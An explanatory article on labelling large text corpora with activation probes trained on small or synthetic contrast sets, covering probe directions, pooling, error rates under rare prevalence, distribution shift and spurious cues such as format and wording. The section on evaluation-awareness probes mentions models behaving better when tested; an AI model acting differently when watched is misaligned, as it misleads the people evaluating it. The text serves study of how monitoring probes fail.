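# Labelling a large text corpus with a probe trained on a small set: how reliable the concept labels are

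## What is a probe label, and how does a small set come to label a large corpus?

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text. Researchers train probes to detect concepts such as harmfulness, deception or medical content, usually on a few hundred or a few thousand examples chosen or written for the purpose. Some then run the probe over a far larger collection, such as a million logged chats, the web pages that will be used to train a new model, or the hundreds of thousands of preference pairs (a prompt with one preferred and one rejected answer) used to train a chat assistant. The probe gives each item a number, called the probe score. The probe label is a yes or no that depends on how the score compares with a threshold. People use these labels to decide which texts to delete from a training set, to choose which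 texts to read, and to estimate how common a concept is.

The technique is about ten years old. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted simple classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. As in that comparison, the measurement still must not change the model, so only the probe is trained.

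The main attraction of a probe is that it costs less than having a large language model read every text and give a verdict. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) points out that checking live traffic with a second model of similar strength could double the bill, whereas the deployed model already computes the numbers a probe needs. No model is already running over a stored corpus, so labelling it requires one pass over each text. That pass can use a fairly small model, though, and it produces no written answer. It also serves any number of probes, since each extra concept adds little more than a few multiplications.

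Below, the small curated collection is the source set and the large one the target corpus.

### From a text to a vector

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, typically several thousand numbers long, called the token's activation at that layer. One complete run through the layers is called a forward pass. In most chat models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the tokens before it.

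A probe usually reads a single layer of the model. Kramár and colleagues chose one from the middle. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used their source set of synthetic data to choose the layer as well as to train the probe. They selected layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, splitting the data into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until each part had served as the test set.

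### Two ways to find the direction

A linear probe scores an activation *a* with a learned direction *w* and a constant *b*:

s = w · a + b

The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Geometrically, the score measures how far the activation lies along the direction.

Logistic regression finds *w* and *b* by optimisation. It turns each score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts the parameters to make the following sum over the source set as small as possible, where y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one:

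−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

Confident wrong answers add the most to this sum. As Alain and Bengio note, the problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

The difference-of-means probe needs no optimiser. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative ones, and subtract:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses both kinds and scores texts with a dot product in each case. The two kinds differ only in how *w* is obtained.

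Logistic regression and the difference of means can give a probe different directions. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe a case in which truth has one direction in activation space and an unrelated property has another that is not at right angles to it. If the statements vary in that property, logistic regression tilts its direction away from the truth direction to reduce the interference, while the difference of means still points along the truth direction. The tilt helps on new data of the same kind as the source set, and Marks and Tegmark give a correction that applies a similar tilt to the difference of means for use on such data. There is less reason to expect the tilt to help on a corpus that varies in other ways.

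### Contrast pairs

The difference of means captures every average difference between the positive and negative examples, including those unrelated to the concept. If the harmful examples are longer than the harmless ones, *w* will partly reflect length. The standard remedy is to use contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ in the concept and, ideally, in nothing else. Whatever the two texts share cancels in the subtraction.

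Natural text rarely contains such pairs, and for many concepts it contains few positive examples at all. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 2–3% of one public collection of assistant conversations is toxic. At 2.5%, someone reading at random would have to read about 20,000 texts to find 500 toxic ones. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) studied probes trained on a handful of positives and thousands of negatives, using spam and honesty tasks. Adding positives written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse.

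Most recent work has a language model write the entire source set. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), a model supplied 100 subjects per concept, and a template turned each subject into a pair of short sentences, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) instructs an AI agent to write 25 pairs and vary their grammar, because a direction built from sentences with the same structure may partly represent that structure.

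Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, built source sets for 1,036 concepts, each from a one-sentence description. A model wrote a shared setup, then two stories from it, one showing the concept and one showing its opposite. This produced 1,000 stories for each side of each concept, across five languages and ten genres, at a cost of about $0.48 per concept. They treat a direction as defined by the pair being contrasted, so honesty set against deception would give a different probe from honesty set against tact.

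With 8 stories a side, their probes separated unseen stories fairly well, yet two probes trained on different sets of this size pointed in clearly different directions. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories a side, it rose above 0.9. A probe can therefore separate unseen stories fairly well with far fewer training examples than it needs for a stable direction.

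Pairs that take little effort to produce also need checking. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, a few words tended to give away the label. So they had the model invent situations first and then write messages, and they removed examples dominated by such words or whose stakes were ambiguous. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) uses about 250 pairs for each of 17 concepts and includes a pair only if several models agreed on its label. Human raters still found only 119 of 180 sampled pairs clean on a first pass.

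### One text from start to finish

Suppose the concept is "request for harmful help" and the target corpus contains the message "Help me pick locks". To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, assume each word is one token and each activation has three numbers instead of thousands. All the figures are invented.

In the source set, the positive examples have a mean activation of (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) and the negative examples have a mean of (0.0, 0.5, 2.0). Subtracting the negative mean from the positive mean gives w = (2, 0, −1). A sensible constant is b = −0.5, which puts a score of zero halfway between the two means. A forward pass over the message then produces four activations, and the probe scores each one.

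| Token | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Help | (0.5, 1.0, 1.0) | −0.5 |
| me | (0.0, 0.2, 1.0) | −1.5 |
| pick | (1.0, 0.8, 1.0) | 0.5 |
| locks | (2.5, 0.0, 1.0) | 3.5 |

Each message must have a single score, so the four scores are combined by a rule called pooling. Mean pooling averages the activations to (1.0, 0.5, 1.0), and the dot product of this average with *w*, plus the constant, is 0.5. Averaging the four scores gives the same result because the probe is linear. With a threshold of 0, the label is yes because 0.5 is above it.

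Other pooling rules give different scores. Taking the maximum gives 3.5, from "locks". So does taking the last token, a common choice because its activation can draw on the whole text. McKenzie and colleagues also list the highest average over any window of neighbouring tokens and two kinds of weighted average. One gives more weight to tokens with higher scores, and the other uses weights that the probe learns. If the threshold in the example were raised to 1, mean pooling would give a no and the maximum would give a yes for the same message and direction.

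The label records only which side of the probe's decision boundary the pooled activation fell on. Neither answer shows whether the message is harmful, since a hobbyist might type those four words.

### Labels, rankings and groups

The simplest use of the scores is to turn them into yes-or-no labels by choosing a threshold. Anyone who wants to filter a training set or count how often a concept appears needs these labels.

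Ranking all the items by score and taking the top ones avoids that commitment. Scherbakov and colleagues scored samples of 128,000 items from a chat collection and from a web corpus, kept the top 128 candidates for each side of each concept, and had a language model check them. Every concept had at least one confirmed example in each model family they tested, and more than 900 of the 1,036 had at least 64. This is good evidence that true examples collect at the top of the list, but it doesn't show how many more lie further down, which matters if the goal is to remove every instance rather than to find some examples. Kowal and colleagues ranked training examples by the plain dot product between activation and concept direction, and Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, ranked 378,341 preference pairs by a related measure.

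The third use is grouping a corpus by concept to see what it contains. A researcher can do this with one probe per concept, but only for concepts that someone thought of beforehand. For other concepts, researchers often use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network that learns to reconstruct each activation from a few active components out of many thousands. Each component has a direction, called an SAE feature. Kowal and colleagues group training examples by the features active on them, so one text can belong to several groups.

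A probe is trained for a chosen concept and learns its direction from labelled examples. When SAE features are used as labels instead, the SAE first finds directions without any labelled examples, and a person or a language model then names a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. The name is a guess about what those texts have in common.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, combined the two. They wanted to mark medical tokens in a pretraining corpus but had no token-level labels. They used one language model to describe each feature of an existing SAE and another to sort the descriptions into medical and non-medical. About 600 features passed a quality check. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with at least some medical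 activity. Running the SAE over the full corpus would have taken too much compute, so they labelled a subset this way and trained a linear probe on a much smaller model to label the rest. Another reason to use a probe is that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared classifiers built on SAE features with ordinary classifiers across 113 datasets and found no consistent gain from the features.

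### Measuring the errors

A probe scores each text individually, but its accuracy is defined only for a particular collection of texts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction explicit. For example, one could measure a probe's accuracy on 1,000 invented chats by comparing its labels with the judgments of people who have read them.

| | Probe label: yes | Probe label: no | Total |
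|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly harmless | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged chats that are truly harmful, here 80 of 170, or 47%. Recall is the share of truly harmful chats that the probe flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless chats that the probe flags, 90 of 900, or 10%. More than half the flags are wrong even though this rate is only 10%, because harmless chats far outnumber harmful ones. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because the probe labels 890 of the 1,000 chats correctly, while labelling every chat harmless would be correct for 900.

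Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Rathi and Radford chose the threshold that gave the highest F1, the harmonic mean of the two, on held-out web documents. F1 is 0.59 in this table. It weights false alarms and misses equally, which suits a research comparison, but someone removing dangerous material might accept many false alarms to miss less of it.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1, and no threshold is needed. The table's 100 harmful and 900 harmless chats form 90,000 pairs. In 72% of them, the harmful chat is above the threshold and the harmless one below it, so the order is right. In 2%, the positions are reversed, so the order is wrong. In the remaining 26%, both chats are on the same side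 of the threshold, and the table does not show which scored higher. The table is therefore compatible with any AUROC from 0.72 to 0.98. A high AUROC also does not determine precision or recall at the threshold in use. Precision depends on prevalence too, which is the share of the corpus that truly has the concept. All these measures can change under distribution shift, which is any difference between the source set and the target corpus.

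A probe is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the concept is present. If it gives 50 chats a probability of about 0.7, roughly 35 of them should be harmful. A probe can rank every text correctly and still be miscalibrated. The lock-picking message had a score of 0.5, which the logistic formula turns into a probability of 0.62. Multiplying *w* and *b* by ten would raise that probability to 0.99 without changing any label or ranking in the corpus. The length of a difference-of-means vector depends on the scale of the model's activations, so a separate fitting step is needed to turn its scores into probabilities. Optimised probes can also be miscalibrated. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to send uncertain cases to a larger model, but their probes were imperfectly calibrated, so they picked the texts closest to the median score instead of those closest to 0.5.

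## Why can a probe that is nearly perfect on its training pairs fail on the corpus?

High accuracy on the training pairs shows that one direction separates those texts, but the corpus usually differs from them in several ways at once. Changing the threshold, or how scores are converted to probabilities, can correct some of the resulting errors. Other errors come from the direction itself and remain whatever threshold is used.

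### Three kinds of shift

Let x be a text and y its true label. Under covariate shift, the mix of texts, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label for a given text, P(y | x), stays the same. This happens when someone trains a probe on tidy two-sentence requests in English and runs it over long, misspelt chats in forty languages.

Under prevalence shift, also called label shift or prior probability shift, the concept becomes rarer or more common, so P(y) changes, but the distribution of texts within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. A set of contrast pairs is half positive by construction, while the share of positives in a corpus of chats might be 1 in 500.

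Under concept shift, the meaning of the label changes, so the same text should be labelled differently and P(y | x) changes. The source set may count "Help me pick locks" as a request for harmful help, but in a corpus from an online course for locksmiths, the same request is homework and should not count as harmful. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) formally defines all three kinds of shift.

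Recalibration keeps the probe's direction and changes only how a score turns into a probability or a label. Higher scores still get higher probabilities, so the ranking of the texts stays as it was. That is enough to repair the probabilities after a prevalence shift. As *Shift Happens* (2021) explains, the correction follows from Bayes' theorem:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the concept in the corpus / odds of the concept in the source set)

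Suppose a well-calibrated probe is trained on balanced pairs and run on a corpus in which 0.2% of the chats are positive. The overall odds that a chat is positive fall from 1 in the training set to 1/499 in the corpus. For a chat that the probe gives a probability of 0.99, correcting for this lower prevalence changes the odds from 99 to 1 to 99 to 499, a probability of 17%. For a logistic probe, the correction is the same as lowering the constant *b* by 6.2. It requires knowing the prevalence in the corpus, and estimating that is often the reason for running the probe.

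After a covariate shift, recalibration helps only if the scores have moved without changing their order much. Concept shift is harder still. *Shift Happens* describes it as difficult to adapt to in general, because the relation between text and label has changed in an unknown way. It can also be hard to tell which shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish prevalence shift from covariate shift. If twice as many chats as expected score high, the corpus may contain more harmful requests or more harmless questions from lock-picking hobbyists, and someone has to read some of the chats to find out which.

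### A model with two features

A simple example shows how a direction can be nearly perfect on one collection and useless on another. Suppose each text's activation has two numbers, the first for the concept and the second for a spurious cue such as length. In the source set, positive texts average (1, 3) and negative texts average (−1, −3), so the gap between the averages is three times as large for the cue as for the concept. Both numbers also have independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1.

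Subtracting the negative mean from the positive mean gives (2, 6), which has the same direction as (1, 3), so a text's score is its concept reading plus three times its cue reading. Positive texts average 1 + 9 = 10, and the noise in the score has a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16. With a threshold of 0, the average positive text is 3.16 standard deviations above the threshold and the average negative text is equally far below it, so the probe labels 99.9% of the source set correctly.

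In a corpus where half the texts are positive, half have the cue, and the two are unrelated, the probe is still right 99.9% of the time when cue and concept agree. But a positive text without the cue averages (1, −3), so it scores 1 − 9 = −8 on average. This is 2.5 standard deviations on the wrong side of the threshold, and the probe labels only 0.6% of such texts correctly. Overall accuracy is about 50%, and AUROC drops from almost exactly 1 to 0.59.

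| Direction | Accuracy on the source set | Accuracy on the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and cue, (1, 3) | 99.9% | 50% |
| Cue only, (0, 1) | 99.9% | 50% |
| Concept only, (1, 0) | 84% | 84% |

Held-out pairs from the same source cannot reveal the problem, because the cue and the label agree in them too. Anyone who used held-out accuracy to choose among these three directions would reject the only one that works on the corpus. More data of the same kind would not help either, because (1, 3) is the best possible linear direction for this source set, and logistic regression with unlimited examples would also find it. A useful test has to include texts in which the cue does not match the concept.

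Making the concept clearer than it is in this model does not remove the problem. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) considered a concept whose own features separate the two classes perfectly, and a probe trained to leave the widest possible gap between them. Logistic regression tends to end up near this solution after long training on such data. They proved that the probe still gives weight to a correlated cue if the cue also separates the examples closest to the boundary, because using the cue widens the gap. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, had also found linear classifiers relying on spurious cues in tasks that were easy to learn without them.

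A training method can tell the concept and the cue apart only if some training examples have one without the other. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) studied a similar model in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. Their remedy, whitening, rescales the activations before training so that they vary equally in every direction, which stops the probe from favouring a cue merely because it varies a lot. In their simulation, the cue pointed the wrong way in about 10% of the training examples and the noise was much lower. Whitening brought accuracy on the shifted data close to perfect as long as there were fewer noise features than examples.

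The theorem excludes the case in which cue and label always agree. The two-feature model is such a case, and whitening leaves its direction at exactly (1, 3). If the cue disagreed with the label in 10% of the source set, the ordinary difference of means would still label about 50% of the corpus correctly, and the whitened version about 63%. The concept-only direction would still be 21 points better than the whitened version.

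When a probe fails this way, the activations may still encode the concept. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. They failed on unfamiliar data, although probes trained on that data worked well. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a probe trained on source data nearly matched one trained on target data when restricted to 8 to 15 well-chosen directions. However, the method for finding those directions used labels from the target data, which someone labelling a new corpus doesn't have.

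In the model, the kind of shift also depends on which inputs are used. A text with a concept reading of 0 and a cue reading of 3 is almost certainly positive in the source set, but has an even chance of being positive in the corpus. If x consists of only these two readings, P(y | x) has changed, which is concept shift. Yet the definition of the concept is the same, and a person reading the full texts might apply the same rule to both collections.

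### Rare concepts

Even if a probe's direction is sound, its precision can be low when the concept is much rarer in the corpus than in the training pairs. Suppose a probe has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and keeps both rates on a corpus of 1,000,000 chats, of which 0.2% are positive. It would correctly flag 1,800 chats and wrongly flag 9,980, so only about 15% of the chats it flagged would be positive.

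| | Balanced test set of 2,000 | Corpus of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive chats | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| True flags (90% of positives) | 900 | 1,800 |
| False flags (1% of negatives) | 10 | 9,980 |
| Precision | 99% | 15% |

About 85% of flagged chats are harmless. Correcting the probe's probabilities with Bayes' theorem would make this visible, but it would not improve the flags, because the chats would keep the same ranking. To reach 90% precision while catching 90% of the positives, the probe would need a false positive rate of 0.02%.

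Some important concepts are rarer still. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an initial estimate that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that prevalence, the same probe would have a precision of about 4%. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

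A small source set has too few negative examples to establish that a probe's false positive rate is low enough. If the probe flags none of 1,000 negatives, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. On the corpus, a rate of 0.3% would mean nearly 3,000 false flags and a precision of 38%. The corpus's negatives may also be harder to classify than those 1,000, which come from the source set.

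A high AUROC is weak evidence that a probe will label a rare concept reliably, because AUROC averages over the whole ranking and only the small part near the top matters when the concept is rare. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors for language-model agents that combined activations with observable behaviour. On one dataset, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of the positive cases at a threshold meant to keep the false positive rate within 5%. If 0.2% of chats contain the concept, even a 5% false positive rate would produce about 25 times as many false flags as there are positive chats.

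### Good rankings with bad thresholds

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank texts within the same collection. If every score in the corpus rises by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but the threshold is now in the wrong place. Linear probes are prone to this. If all the corpus texts share a property that the source texts lack, such as a chat template, their activations may all gain roughly the same vector δ, which changes every score by roughly *w* · δ.

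Suppose negative texts in the source set score 0 on average and positive texts score 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.64 gives a false positive rate of 5% and a recall of 91%. If every score in the corpus is 1 point higher, the same threshold flags 26% of the negatives, but AUROC stays at 0.98.

The same thing happens outside language models. *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* describes a test on models that predict risk from blood glucose readings. Adding 20 mg/dL to every reading caused no notable drop in AUROC but a large drop in recall.

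*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect for difference-of-means probes that detect rule violations. It applied the direction and threshold from each of 20 regulatory domains, such as data protection and healthcare, to every other domain. Average AUROC hardly changed, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. But a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate in one domain gave a median rate of 7% in the others, and 26–31% at the 95th percentile of domain pairs. Calibration also worsened, with the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies rising from 0.023 to 0.156. All 20 domains came from one benchmark with a common format, so a threshold could well transfer worse from synthetic pairs to web pages.

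In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), the best threshold for a classifier of malicious prompts varied even more, from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset.

When only the threshold has failed, a few labelled texts from the corpus may be enough to reset it, and sometimes no labels are needed. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) studied a cancer detector in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. Its AUROC held up on new mammography scanners, but its balance of recall and false alarms changed. They stretched and shifted the scores from each new scanner until their distribution matched that of the original one, which largely restored the balance with as few as 250 unlabelled cases.

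That method suited their problem because about 2% of the images from each scanner were positive. It would fail badly with contrast pairs, because matching a corpus's scores to those of a balanced source set would put about half the corpus above the threshold, however rare the concept was.

A new threshold cannot fix a fall in AUROC, because it does not change how the probe ranks the texts. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five probes had AUROCs of 0.996–0.999 on the kind of contrast they had learned, but 0.701–0.860 on closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Even with a new threshold chosen on matched pairs, their error was 23–33%.

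### The top of the ranking

A text can score very high because it is an extreme case of a cue that the probe learned in place of the concept. Keeping only the highest-scoring texts therefore may not select the most reliable labels.

In the two-feature model, we can again use a million chats with 2,000 positives, and assume that half of all chats have the cue whether or not they are positive. Ranking the chats along (1, 3) then puts only about 12 positives in the top 1,000, compared with about 240 for the concept-only direction.

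This happens because a positive chat with the cue scores 10 on average and a negative chat with the cue scores 8, a difference smaller than the noise. There are also 499 such negatives for every such positive, so the top of the list fills up with negatives that have unusually high cue readings. The cue has three times the weight of the concept, so it accounts for nine tenths of the amount by which a high-scoring chat exceeds its group's average. Among the top 1,000 chats, the average cue reading is about 6, twice the normal reading for chats with the cue. The average concept reading is about 0, halfway between the two classes.

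Deleting those 1,000 chats to clean a training set would remove only 12 of the 2,000 harmful ones, along with 988 harmless chats that have an extreme cue. The harmful chats that lack the cue have an average score of −8, so someone reading down from the highest score would go through nearly half a million other chats before reaching most of them.

Real rankings can be much better than this, as Scherbakov and colleagues' were. But even if a high share of the top-ranked examples are true, the probe may still be relying on a cue. The confirmed examples may be the ones that happen to have that cue, which would make them a poor guide to what the concept looks like in the rest of the corpus.

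### A bound on the error

Learning theory can limit how much worse a probe does on new data. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) applies such a limit to a closely related problem. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model turns the activations of an existing image network into scores for named concepts such as "striped", then classifies the image from those scores alone. The images in the final task rarely have concept labels, so researchers often learn the concept scores on a separate dataset, just as they would train a probe on a source set and then run it over a corpus.

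The bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. In the terms used here, it is:

error on the corpus ≤ error on the source set + ½d + Ω + λ

The term d measures how much the source set and the corpus differ. Any two of the available rules, here linear ones, disagree on some fraction of each collection, and d is twice the largest gap between those fractions that any pair can produce. Ω accounts for the error in estimating d from finite samples. λ is the lowest combined error on the two collections that any single rule can achieve. Ben-David and colleagues point out that if λ is large, no rule works well on both collections, so training on the source set alone is unlikely to produce a good rule for the corpus.

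Schmalwasser and colleagues assume covariate shift, meaning that the same correct rule applies to both collections, so they treat λ as negligible. For a fixed type of probe and fixed sample sizes, the error then depends mainly on d. They estimate d without concept labels by training a classifier to tell source activations from task activations. The better the classifier does, the larger d is. On synthetic images of coloured and textured shapes, this estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual error. Concept scores learned from abstract patterns were 98% accurate on those patterns and 77% accurate on the task images.

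Another of their results looks like a threshold failure. When the auxiliary images were quite similar to those in the task, the learned directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true ones, yet accuracy fell from 100% to 70%.

The weak point is the assumption about λ. In the balanced two-feature corpus, the error on the source set is 0.001, ½d is 0.34 and λ is 0.26. If the samples are large enough to ignore Ω, the bound is 0.60, and the actual error of 0.50 is below it. Without λ, the bound would be 0.34, which is lower than the actual error. One correct rule for the texts may exist, but λ depends on whether a linear rule on the activations can express it, and checking this requires labels from the corpus. The estimate of d can also be too low. The best linear classifier would tell these two collections apart with less than 58% accuracy, which would put ½d at about 0.15 instead of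 0.34.

Even a valid bound limits only the overall error rate, which is a poor measure for a rare concept. In the corpus with 0.2% positives, a probe could miss every positive chat and still satisfy an error bound as tight as 0.2%.

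## What does a probe pick up besides the concept: format, wording, length or refusal?

Unlike the two-feature model, which had one cue in a known place, real source sets have many cues, and nobody has a list of them. Researchers look for them by testing probes on texts where a suspected cue and the label disagree, or by checking how well a much simpler classifier does using only the cue. Most of this work concerns a text's format, wording and length, and whether the model reading it would refuse to answer.

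### Format

Several groups have trained probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model might behave better when tested, which would make test results misleading. The positive examples usually come from benchmarks, the standard question sets for scoring models, and the negative examples from user chats. Benchmark questions have a rigid layout, often with lettered answer options, that chats rarely share, so a probe can separate the two groups by layout alone.

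*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested this by crossing context (evaluation or deployment) with format (benchmark or casual). The benchmark-format evaluations came from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the casual evaluations were opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues. The casual deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. For the benchmark-format deployment prompts, a language model rewrote ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems.

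Benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for ShareGPT messages. Devbunova therefore sampled the messages to match the questions' lengths, which left 1,076 prompts in each group.

The standard probe was a logistic regression on last-token activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained only on the benchmark evaluations and the casual chats. A second probe was trained on all four groups, so each format appeared with both labels. The table shows how often each probe labelled a prompt as an evaluation.

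| Probe | Benchmark-format evaluations | Casual evaluations | Casual deployment | Deployment in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Trained on all four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe behaved like a format detector. At every layer tested, it was almost perfect on the two groups it trained on and almost always wrong on the other two. When the same chats had a formal, academic tone but no benchmark layout, it labelled almost none of them as evaluations, so it was responding to the layout, not the tone. Some rewrites had accidentally included answers. Before Devbunova removed these, the probe labelled only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations, which made it look less dependent on format than it was.

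The second row is weaker evidence than the first, although it appears to show a fix. Devbunova tested the second probe on a held-out fifth of the same four collections, so it could have succeeded by identifying which collection each text came from. If each collection forms its own cluster, a linear probe can easily learn any labelling of the four, including a meaningless one. Even in three dimensions, a plane can split four points into any two groups unless all four lie in one plane, and activations have thousands of dimensions.

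The casual evaluations are the weakest group in this respect. They all come from MuTual and are shorter than the other prompts. Each is an opening line of dialogue without its test question, so little in it shows that it belongs to a test. Devbunova calls them an approximation. The 100% could therefore mean that the probe recognises MuTual.

Devbunova's results on AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing chat models, also support this suspicion. Neither probe labelled any of the requests as an evaluation. The requests look like what a malicious user would write, so they may contain nothing that marks them as an evaluation, but an opening line from MuTual doesn't either.

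An easy control would be to retrain the probe with meaningless labels, for instance by grouping benchmark evaluations with casual chats. If it still scored near 100%, the original probe's high accuracy would be weak evidence that it detects evaluation context. A stronger test would be to try the probe on casual evaluations from a dataset not used in training.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) took probes that had been trained on other contrast pairs and tested them on Devbunova's four groups. Across ten Gemma models, AUROC was 0.63–0.75 at the best layer and 0.46–0.60 averaged over all layers. Picking the best layer after seeing the results inflates the higher figures. Some signal may carry across formats, but it is far weaker than the second row of the table suggests. Asking models directly did not work well either, and the best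 of 32 runs reached an AUROC of 0.622.

### Wording

Harmful requests and ordinary instructions also use different words and sentence patterns. In *False Sense of Security* (2025; Findings of ACL 2026), Wang, Wei and colleagues tested how much probes for malicious requests depend on these differences. They trained each probe on one harmless and one harmful dataset, using the last token's activation in the last layer. Accuracy on held-out texts from the same two datasets was above 98%.

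They had trained the probes on harmless everyday instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either ForbiddenQuestions or BeaverTailsEval. They then ran the probes on new datasets, using the harmless instructions in Dolly and the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench. A perfect probe would flag 0% of Dolly and 100% of the other two. The table gives the results for two of the seven models.

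| Model and harmful training set | Accuracy on own datasets | Dolly flagged | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B, BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

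Someone using the last of these probes to remove harmful requests from a corpus would keep nearly every request like those in AdvBench and delete a tenth of the harmless instructions. In six of the seven models, the probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly instructions than of the harmful HarmBench requests. A misplaced threshold cannot be the only cause of these errors, because changing the threshold would not correct the probe's poor ranking of the texts.

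One possible explanation is grammar. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca has many commands, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". A probe trained on these two sets could learn to label questions as harmful and commands as harmless. AdvBench requests are typically commands, such as "Suggest methods for obtaining and using firearms illegally", so this probe would miss them. It would also flag some of Dolly's harmless questions.

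Grammar probably doesn't explain everything, though. Dolly contains many questions, yet the probes trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged only 5–11% of it. They may have responded to the combination of a question and a suspicious topic. Wang and colleagues did not test grammar separately. A follow-up test could rewrite the AdvBench commands as questions that make the same requests, then check whether the probe starts to flag them.

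### One harmless dataset and one harmful dataset

Training on only two datasets makes the failure more likely. If every harmful text comes from one dataset and every harmless text from the other, anything that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. The result is therefore stronger evidence about probes trained this way than about what probes can learn in general.

*When Benchmarks Lie* used 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts and left out one dataset at a time for testing. When HarmBench was left out, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 43% to 65% of it, depending on which token the probe read. Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model had flagged 7.5% or 29%. The studies differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but training on more varied data probably helped a lot.

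A probe for malicious prompts had an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test texts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when the test dataset was new. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the raw activations 89% of the time. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so the probe could easily use the dataset as a shortcut to the label. But accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points across five datasets that contained both kinds, so mixing the labels within each dataset was not enough to prevent the drop. Several standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and projecting out directions that identify the dataset, also failed to close the gap.

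### Harmless rewrites with the same sentence pattern

Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous parts of harmful requests with innocent ones while keeping the sentence patterns, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes, trained on the harmful originals and a harmless dataset, labelled only 8–37% of these rewrites correctly.

The correct label for a rewrite is "harmless", so low accuracy means that the probes wrongly flagged 63–92% of the rewrites as harmful. It doesn't mean that they missed harmful texts, although that error would also lower accuracy.

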